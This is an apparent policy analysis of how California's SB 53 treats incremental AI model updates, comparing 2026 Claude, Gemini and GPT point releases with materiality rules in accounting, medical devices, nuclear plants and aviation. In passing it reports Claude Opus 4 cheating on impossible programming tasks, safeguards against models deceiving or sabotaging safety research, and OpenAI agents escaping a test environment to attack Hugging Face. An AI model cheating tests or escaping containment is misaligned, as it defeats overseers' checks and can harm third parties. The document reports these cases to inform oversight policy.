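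Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4 solved 16. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −18 to 29 percentage points for the true difference. The real uncertainty is smaller because both models attempted the same challenges, but this result alone isn't enough to show that the gain was negligible. Anthropic's conclusion is more convincing because many different tests supported it.

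The company left out the most expensive tests. It ran no trials of how much the model helps human participants, no expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour) and no new tests with government partners. It also skipped one of its two suites of AI research tasks, and tested responses to harmful requests only in English. A developer that expects little change can reasonably save money by skipping tests, but the ones skipped here are also the most likely to reveal an unexpected change.

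Anthropic used the addendum to correct mistakes in its report on Opus 4. When told not to cheat on impossible programming tasks, Opus 4 had cheated 19% of the time, not the 5% first reported. Anthropic also corrected scores on two of the five criteria in a test of whether a model can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Those errors might have stood longer if the company had waited for a large change before publishing again.

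This case counts against the worry that changes will go unreported. Anthropic's own criterion did not require it to test Opus 4.1, but it tested the model and reported the results anyway. However, Opus 4 was both the previous version and the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, so the two possible baselines were the same model. They would have differed only if Anthropic had gone on to release an Opus 4.2 and 4.3 in the same way.

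### Point releases in 2026

The table lists updates and point releases from 2026, the first year of California's reporting duty. It includes only models whose developers published a card, so it can't show how often companies change a model without publishing one.

| Release | What the developer published | Date of the card | Severe-risk results reused | New work on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
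| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Short card | 19 May | Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment | Comparison with 3.1 Pro; extra hacking tests |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 244-page card | Six weeks after Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview as a comparison | Tests on weapons, AI research, misalignment and hacking |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Short card | 21 July | Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment | Comparison with 3.1 Pro; extra hacking tests |
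| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | Card for the update | 6 August, day of release | July versions' results on one biology test and on AI self-improvement | Biology tests; hacking tests on near-final versions |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Card and separate safety report | 13 August | None | Full assessment |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Short card | 2 September, day of release | Gemini 3.7 Flash's assessment | Comparison with 3.7 Flash |

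Google published much faster than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its four Flash model cards, it doesn't say whether it regards each model as "new" or "substantially modified" under California's law, or as neither. A developer that publishes something for every named release can avoid answering that question. It still has to decide how much of an old assessment to reuse, and the companies made different choices.

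The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card, that Anthropic tested the model thoroughly even though it came only six weeks after Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that without safeguards Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests, but concluded that it did not surpass Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, and that catastrophic risk remained low. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Anthropic thus kept testing incremental models after it dropped its fourfold compute trigger in February 2026.

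OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra parallel computation to answer, more selectively. It generally applied the results for ordinary GPT-5.5 to Pro, and tested Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks", according to the system card as quoted by the blog 4o4-ai. OpenAI therefore had to judge what the extra computation might do before running those tests. This judgement matters more for hacking than for most other risks, because extra computation can substantially raise scores on hacking exercises.

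### Four Flash models and two full assessments

Google's Flash models are the closest real equivalent to the series of ten small updates. Between May and September 2026, Google released four Flash models, each built on the one before, and fully assessed only one of them. The technology site tbreak reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash was the third Flash release in six weeks.

Google first relied on a stronger model's assessment for a Flash model in December 2025, when its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* used the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable". That reason was weaker by May 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) showed the new model beating Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fully assessed model, on ten of the thirteen scores listed for both. The new model trails on abstract puzzles, academic questions and one test of long documents.

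The reason no longer fitted the published scores when Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), shows the new model beating Gemini 3.1 Pro on every benchmark listed. It scores 49% against 3.1 Pro's 12% on a test of long software projects, and 63.9% against 42.6% on a test of machine-learning engineering. Google still described 3.1 Pro as its "most generally capable model" when it published the card, perhaps because 3.1 Pro is better at things the card doesn't list.

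Google concluded that 3.6 Flash had no material increase in performance over 3.1 Pro in the areas its safety framework covers. One of those areas is AI research, so a 21-point gain in machine-learning engineering could be material. Google may have had good evidence from more specific tests, but the only such evidence in the card is that extra hacking tests found the model below the critical level.

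The company chose a good baseline. Its framework doesn't specify one, but its staff compared both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, the last fully assessed model. On the software test, 3.6 Flash scored 12 points higher than its predecessor and 37 points higher than 3.1 Pro. Someone still has to decide whether 37 points is material, so this baseline doesn't guarantee another full assessment, but it lets that person judge the whole gain since the last one.

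Google fully assessed the next model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached none of the framework's critical levels. 3.6 Flash was very likely below those levels too, because 3.7 Flash was built on it and scored higher on most tests. If 3.7 Flash had reached a critical level, customers might already have been using a dangerous model for three weeks, or for twelve if 3.5 Flash had also reached one.

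In the full assessment, experts who tested 3.7 Flash on weapons scenarios found that it gave them modest help beyond what they could find on the web, and some obtained accurate instructions for every stage. The lighter checks had not reported this. Google decided that the model had reached an "alert threshold", a warning level below the critical one, for both weapons and hacking. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention an earlier alert only for hacking, and Google ran extra tests only in that area. The weapons alert may reflect growth in ability since February, but it may also reflect a change in method, because Google assessed 3.7 Flash under a framework dated April 2026.

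Three weeks later, Google relied on those results for the next release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers. According to tbreak, the launch announcement claimed substantial overall gains. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve at financial analysis without improving at making weapons.

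But the starting point was now closer to the line, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached alert thresholds in two areas. After earlier models reached the alert threshold for hacking, Google ran additional hacking tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash and reported the outcome. The card for 3.8 Flash doesn't mention additional tests in either of the two areas, though the assessments behind Google's statement may have included some. The card would be more useful if it gave the scores from those assessments, because a small gain matters more in a model that has already reached an alert threshold.

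### Same name, different model

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026 without renaming them. ChatGPT's ordinary conversations used the new versions, while Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and ChatGPT Work still used the July versions. For a time, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant two different models, depending on the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by month.

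OpenAI put the August versions in the same risk categories as the July ones, which were "High" for biology and hacking but not for AI self-improvement. It reran most of its biology tests. On two that measure progress towards the "Critical" level, the August version of Sol scored slightly lower than July's. It scored 5.3% on predicting which proteins will bind, where the threshold was 30%, and 12.6% on designing DNA sequences, where the threshold was 90%.

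The company skipped the third such test, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell will package. Under its majority rule, two low results out of three were already enough to decide the category. Skipping the test is logical if the only purpose is to assign a category, but it is less helpful to someone tracking change, because the July version had come closest to the threshold on this test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600.

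OpenAI ran the hacking tests on near-final versions and said it had added no training designed to improve hacking after that. Sol scored 97% on one set of challenges, which had become too easy to measure further gains. The only test listed for the Critical level requires a model to find weaknesses in widely used software and build working attacks, and OpenAI reports no result for it in the hacking section of the card. OpenAI instead placed both models below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. It ran no new tests of AI self-improvement for the same reason.

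These shortcuts are reasonable for an update released within weeks of a full assessment. They would be much less reasonable if OpenAI judged a September version by its similarity to August's, and then an October version by its similarity to September's.

The hacking results also show that capability doesn't rise with every release. In simulated attacks on a whole network, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 77% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 passed 69%, GPT-5.5 passed 92% and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol passed 83%. With only 12 or 13 scenarios, one extra success adds about 8 points. The argument about accumulation depends on an upward trend over time, which these figures roughly support, but an evaluator who compared one release only with the previous one could easily have seen a decline.

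GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT default that the August models replaced, offers a rare record of how a model changed while keeping the same name. OpenAI released it on 5 May 2026, writing in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that "small improvements make a big difference" when hundreds of millions of people use a product every day. It updated the model later in May and again in June. The August card compares all three versions with their successor on deliberately difficult prompts. The scores below give the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies.

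| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The May update raised three of these scores by between 15 and 20 points. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes, apparently for the same update, that describe answers as easier to read, more natural and less reliant on bullet points. A user who read only that description would not have known that the model's handling of harmful requests had changed so much, in this case for the better.

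The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to have improved. OpenAI compared the August version of Sol with the June update and found statistically significant declines in its handling of gore, sexual content and self-harm. Compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, the same model had improved on all three. OpenAI chose the less flattering but more useful comparison, which showed how the new version differed from the one users already had. It added a filter for graphic sexual content and reported that a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm.

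For sexual content involving minors, the score fell by about 5 points in June and by less than 2 in August. OpenAI classed the August result as comparable to June's. The total fall since the May update was about 7 points, but the card's table gives no sample sizes, so readers can't judge whether the fall was due to chance. Comparing a model with its previous version works well for catching a sudden loss of protection, as it did for self-harm, but it can miss a gradual one. Developers that update a model every month need to compare each version with both the one it replaces and the last one they fully assessed.

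## How other regulated fields count small changes

American regulators in other fields have long let companies judge their own changes. A public company decides whether an error in its accounts matters, a manufacturer decides whether an altered infusion pump needs a new review, and a nuclear plant operator decides whether it may modify a reactor without permission. Aircraft manufacturers have less freedom because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the formal decision, but they propose the answer, and their employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

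| Field | Who judges first | Comparison | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | The company, then its outside auditor | This year's error and the total built up over the years | Auditor's list of uncorrected errors |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer | The device as last cleared | Written reasons for each change, open to inspectors |
| Nuclear plants | The operator | The plant's safety report, including earlier changes | Written evaluation of each change, with a summary to the regulator at least every 24 months |
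| Aircraft | The manufacturer proposes and the FAA decides | The certified design, with earlier changes taken into account | Certification documents |

### Accounting and the $20 error

The legal meaning of "material" comes from two Supreme Court cases. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), shareholders had voted on the sale of their company after receiving a document that left out facts about the buyer's influence over it. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder might consider important, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. A rule that required a report on every change to an AI model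 would also bury readers in trivia.

Basic v. Levinson (1988) applied this test to a company that had publicly denied merger talks while they were under way. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. It rejected the view of some lower courts that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. By that reasoning, even a small chance that an update gives a model a catastrophic ability could make the update material.

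Accountants had adopted a rule of thumb that an error below 5% was immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, objects to relying exclusively on this rule and states that errors "are not immaterial simply because they fall beneath a numerical threshold". A small error can matter if it makes a loss look like a profit, much as a small gain in capability can matter if it takes a model past a danger threshold.

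A legal alert on FindLaw explains that companies must judge each error alone and together with others, including those from earlier periods. They can't excuse a material error by pointing to another that cancels it out. A deliberate error may break the law even if it is immaterial. The staff wrote the bulletin for errors in financial statements and warned in the Federal Register (1999) that other factors may apply elsewhere, so the bulletin doesn't settle what "material" means in an AI law.

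Companies still measured growing errors in different ways. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years, leaving a balance-sheet liability $100 too high. Each year the company looks at the new $20 and decides it is immaterial.

| Year | Error added that year ("rollover" method) | Total error on the balance sheet ("iron curtain" method) |
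|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

The bulletin doesn't set a materiality threshold for this company, but if $50 were material, the rollover method would never require a correction, while the iron curtain method would require one in year 3. SEC staff knew of companies that had used the rollover method until an error had grown so large that removing it would distort the current year's profit. Some of them then concluded that the error should stay on the balance sheet forever.

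The iron curtain method has a different weakness. Suppose the company removes the whole $100 in year 5. Its closing balance sheet is then correct, so there is no error under this method. But $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years, and recording it in year 5 makes that year's expenses $80 too low. An investor comparing year 5 with year 4 would see an improvement that didn't happen.

The SEC's staff therefore expect companies to use both methods and to adjust their accounts if either produces a material figure. The accumulated figure isn't always the larger one. In the bulletin's second example, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales last year and $50 of next year's sales this year. The balance sheet is wrong by $50, but this year's revenue is $60 too low, because it leaves out the $110 and includes the $50. If the threshold were $55, only the rollover method would produce a material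 figure.

For an AI developer, the $100 corresponds to the model's total change since its last full assessment, and the $20 to the latest update. The parallel isn't exact, because an accountant can remove a $100 error with one entry, while a developer has to retest the model before it can describe it correctly.

The SEC's staff also let a company that had used only one method correct errors from earlier years through a single adjustment to its opening balances, without restating old accounts. To do so, the company had to disclose each error, when and how it arose, and that it had previously considered the error immaterial.

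A company's managers first judge whether an error is material, and its auditor reviews their judgement. Auditing standards require the auditor to keep a list of errors, apart from clearly trivial ones, and to tell the board's audit committee which ones the company hasn't corrected. According to LexBlog, the SEC's Chief Accountant has told companies and auditors to put aside their own biases and take the view of a reasonable investor. That is difficult for managers whose bonuses may depend on the answer. Managers often defend errors well above 5% of earnings as immaterial, for example by arguing that earnings were unusually low that year, and SEC staff tend to defer to them.

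### Medical devices and the last cleared version

Many medical devices reach the American market through a "510(k)", a submission in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81, requires a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change to its intended use. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change meets these criteria. The FDA presents the loose wording as an advantage, writing in *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* that it provides "essential flexibility".

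It has also caused decades of argument. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) says that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently, and that the agency has been trying to clarify the trigger almost since Congress passed the underlying law in 1976. According to Sidley (2017), a law firm, the FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011, but manufacturers claimed that the new version would multiply submissions, and Congress withdrew it the following year. California's officials could expect similar resistance if they tried to define "substantially modified".

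Under the 2017 guidance, which isn't binding, a manufacturer that changes a device should compare it with the device described in its most recently cleared 510(k), rather than with the previous version. When the cumulative effect of the changes reaches the threshold, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k). If it makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. It should also check whether one change involves others. For example, switching from machining a steel part to stamping it may also require a different grade of steel and looser tolerances.

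The FDA requires a manufacturer to submit a new 510(k) if its risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect a device's safety, even if the device then passes its routine tests. If the assessment finds that the change is minor but the tests produce unexpected results, the manufacturer should reconsider whether to submit. Manufacturers that intend a change to make a device much safer or more effective will probably have to submit too, which makes it harder for a company to advertise a change to customers as a breakthrough while describing it to the regulator as minor.

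A manufacturer that decides a change doesn't need a new 510(k) must still document it, and FDA investigators can demand the records. The next 510(k) for the device should also describe such changes if they concern features that the original submission would have covered. A new warning on the label would count, but a new resistor on a circuit board wouldn't. The reviewer can then see how the device has changed since the last clearance, including changes the manufacturer considered too small to report at the time.

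The FDA's companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), applies the same baseline to software. The agency treats every modification as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a "bug fix", "patch" or "tweak". Changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or to restore the device to its cleared specification, usually don't need a new submission. If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability that a software failure will cause harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone. That would be a strict rule for frontier AI, where the harms could be catastrophic and their probabilities are very uncertain.

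Comparing a changed device with the last cleared one prevents drift between clearances, but drift can still happen over a series of clearances. A new device only has to be equivalent to an earlier one, which the FDA may have cleared because it was equivalent to one earlier still. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced this chain for DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip. It ran through 95 devices and more than five decades, and some of the earlier metal-on-metal hips in it had left the market after high failure rates. DePuy didn't have to run a clinical trial before selling the ASR XL, and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced.

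One hip implant case can't show how often such chains go wrong, but it does show that a fixed baseline, whether for an implant or an AI model, is only as reliable as the assessment behind it.

### Approving changes in advance

Machine learning made the FDA's system harder to run, because a company may want to retrain its software more often than officials can review it. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can make the planned changes without another submission. The plans are optional, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised them for devices through each of its main routes to market.

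The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled device. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current written guidance, keeps these three parts.

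Officials gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers on medical images as a doctor works. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the software doesn't miss more cancers or raise more false alarms than the plan permits. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as the original can go on sale without a new submission. The manufacturer does need a new submission to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because that change wasn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety.

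The manufacturer must compare each modified version with the device as it was before any planned changes, and consider how one change affects another. Under the U.S. Code, a company seeking clearance by equivalence must compare its product with the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version altered under a plan. This blocks one way for drift to continue through later products.

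These plans deal with frequent updates better than any other device rule, but they depend on knowing what the product is for. The cancer software has one job, and its performance can be checked with two or three measures. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and to stay within the device's intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model could commit in advance to keeping every update below stated scores for hacking and biology, and to fully assessing any update that exceeded them, but it couldn't list everything else that an update might change.

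### Nuclear plants and the "minimal" increase

Operators of American nuclear plants work under 10 CFR 50.59, a regulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They may change the plant or its procedures without approval unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the operator has already analysed, the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. The other four cover:

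- a new type of accident;
- a malfunction with a new result;
- a change that exceeds or alters a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- a departure from the method of analysis that the operator used to establish the plant's design.

The last criterion prevents an operator from making a change look small by measuring it differently. AI developers often replace their tests, usually for good reasons, but California's law has no comparable rule requiring them to show how the new model would have scored on the old test.

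The baseline for nuclear plants is weaker than the FDA's. Operators compare a change with the plant's safety analysis report "as updated", which includes changes already made under the same rule, so several minimal increases could add up. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC limits this for radiation doses by counting an increase in the calculated dose from an accident as minimal only if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

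Suppose the dose limit is 100 units and the current dose is 50. The first change may add 5 units, which is 10% of the remaining 50. The second may add 4.5, and the tenth only 1.9. After ten changes, the remaining margin would be 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17.4 units. The operator would have used about 65% of its original margin without asking permission, but it could never reach the limit through such changes alone. The guidance also sets a second ceiling, based on the NRC's review criteria, which may stop the increases sooner. Most triggers for AI models stay the same size no matter how close the model is to a danger threshold.

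For each change made under the rule, the operator must record why the change didn't need approval. It must keep the records of changes to the plant until its licence ends, and at least every 24 months it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. California's officials don't receive a comparable list of the changes that AI developers decided for themselves.

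Good records don't guarantee that anyone will spot a mistake. The operator of the San Onofre plant in California installed steam generators of a new design after concluding under 50.59 that the redesign itself needed no licence amendment. In January 2012, a leak led to the discovery of unusual wear in the tubes, and the plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general later found that when the agency inspected the work in 2009, it missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in the operator's evaluation.

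### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft must normally show that the change and any areas it affects meet current safety standards. The manufacturer can use older standards for areas the change doesn't affect, and for the change itself if the FAA finds that it isn't significant.

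On paper, this rule handles accumulated small changes well, because the FAA must consider each change in the context of all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether it is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The test about assumptions resembles the one in the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

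The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which altered its handling in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, erroneous readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA invited aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to join a review of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the process had worked for individual changes but hadn't adequately covered cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. It also found that Boeing hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents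 it submitted. The review recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated unexpectedly, but hadn't simulated the faulty sensor that could cause this or the other alarms that the same fault would set off. The pilots in the two crashes had to deal with all of these at once.

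Boeing also expanded MCAS, which it had first designed for rare high-speed manoeuvres, to work at lower speeds and move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents detailing this revision. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers told investigators that they didn't.

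Boeing had commercial reasons to make the change look small. A U.S. House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting where employees discussed describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

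The crashes had other causes, including the decision to rely on one sensor, and the MAX's certification took about five years, so they are weak evidence about updates that nobody reviews. They are much stronger evidence that a long review can miss a dangerous combination of changes if reviewers assess each one separately, even when a rule requires them to consider earlier changes. An AI developer could make the same mistake by separately approving a better model, a new tool and a longer running time.

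### What would work for AI models

The FDA's baseline would be the easiest feature to adopt. A developer already knows which version it last assessed in full, and can compare each update with that version using existing tests. Writing down the reasons for each decision not to reassess would also take little extra work, at least for updates that engineers already document. The NRC's periodic summary would be useful too, but it would need to come more often than every 24 months. Google released four Gemini Flash models in less than four months, so a report on the NRC's schedule could arrive long after customers had moved on to another model.

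The 10% rule for radiation doses would be harder to copy. Suppose a model succeeds at 45% of the exercises in a hacking test and the developer's danger threshold is 75%. An update could then raise the score by up to 3 points, 10% of the 30-point gap, before it needed approval. But if the scores were as noisy as in the earlier example of ten updates, the developer often couldn't tell whether an update had stayed within that limit. Calculated radiation doses are uncertain too, but operators and the NRC have an agreed method for calculating them.

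Accountants have an even greater advantage because they measure every error in dollars and can add them up. An improvement in a model's virology skills, a weaker filter and a million new users have no common unit. A developer can combine them into one number only by making assumptions about how people will use the model, and those assumptions may be less certain than any of the measurements.

The uses of products in the other fields are also better understood. A device has an intended use, and a nuclear plant's operator has a list of accidents it has analysed, so an inspector can ask whether a change makes a new type of accident possible. People use general-purpose models in ways their developers never considered. An AI version of the "new type of accident" criterion would depend on how thoroughly the developer had listed the possible accidents.

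All four fields have inspectors or auditors who can ask to see a company's reasoning. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, and an FDA investigator can ask a manufacturer why it considered a particular software patch minor. Without these inspectors and auditors, written reasons would mainly help the company that wrote them. Inspectors can still miss serious problems, as they did at San Onofre and with the 737 MAX, but investigators could reconstruct what had gone wrong partly because the companies had to keep records.

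AI developers have one advantage over these industries. A developer that has kept January's model can run the same automated tests on it and on December's in the same week, while an operator can't put an old and a new steam generator through many accidents to compare the results.

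## Who can check a decision that a change was immaterial

When a developer publishes a report on an updated model, outsiders can examine the tests, compare the scores with earlier ones and dispute the conclusions. But a developer that decides an update needs no report normally publishes nothing about that decision, so outsiders may not know which versions the staff compared, or even that there was an update.

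SB 53 doesn't require a developer that decides not to publish a report to give notice, state a reason or keep a record. Its rules for redacting a published report are stricter. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

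Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the law covers a company, because that depends on training computation, which companies often keep secret. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, found only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Anthropic was not on the list, though it had published a compliance framework for the law the month before. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, taking into account whether outsiders could verify them. Its task does not include "substantially modified".

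### What the Attorney General can punish

Under the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't comply with its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but a customer or watchdog group that spots a breach can complain to him and publicise it.

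The section applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a report on a substantially modified model, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The Attorney General might still be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is modest for a large developer. It is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", and late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The act doesn't say how to count violations. In the earlier example of ten 4-point updates, comparing each update with the last assessed version required three reassessments. If a developer owed a report after each reassessment and published none, and a court counted each missing report as a separate violation, the developer would owe at most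 $3 million. A company that cared only about money might accept that risk to avoid delaying three releases. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably deter companies more than the penalty does.

The ban on false statements could sometimes cover changes that the reporting duty misses. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Suppose a company says publicly in December that its model is far below a danger threshold, but it last tested the model in January and has updated it ten times since. The Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading about the model people were using at the time, regardless of the baseline the company had chosen for its reports.

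The company might then rely on an exception, added late in the bill's passage, for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Even if its staff sincerely believed that the model was safe, the company would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable if nobody had tested the December version. It could avoid the problem by saying nothing about the current model.

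The good-faith exception covers only false statements. A developer that honestly but wrongly decides it doesn't owe a report has still failed to publish one, although a court might consider an honest mistake less severe.

### Why a precise promise is riskier

Suppose two companies each release an update that scores 12 points higher on a hacking test than the last assessed version. The first has promised a new report after any gain of at least 10 points, and the second after any gain it "determines to be significant". Neither publishes a report. The Attorney General can use the two test results to prove that the first company broke its promise. Proving the same about the second would require evidence that its staff never made a determination, or that they found the gain significant and ignored the finding.

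The second company has promised the public less and is also less likely to pay a penalty. Both companies have a statutory duty to report on substantially modified models, but because "substantially modified" is undefined, that duty is much harder to enforce than a numerical criterion. A company that considers enforcement therefore has a reason to keep its own criterion vague.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety documents. Neither accusation concerns whether a model was substantially modified, but they illustrate how much the wording matters, because the first depends on an ambiguous sentence and the second on a fairly precise one.

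The first accusation, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

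OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, where it said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without help. According to Fortune, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

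On the Midas Project's reading, an outsider could check compliance by looking up the model's rating and then looking for the safeguards. OpenAI's reading adds a decision, which OpenAI makes itself, about whether the model is autonomous enough to need them. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the clarification with the first model to which the rule might have applied, so nobody could have held it to a settled meaning beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguards again in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

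The Midas Project's second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. It says the company will assess each new model in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the model will get a risk tier from one to three, which determines the protections. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention the tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law in 2026.

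OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent.

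The cards don't list any tiers, but OpenAI might have assigned them privately. That would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, and their results. The accusation therefore looks stronger than the one in February, although no court has ruled on either. The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had written that it would assign tiers "as appropriate".

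### The state's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, after Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded more information from the company and was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

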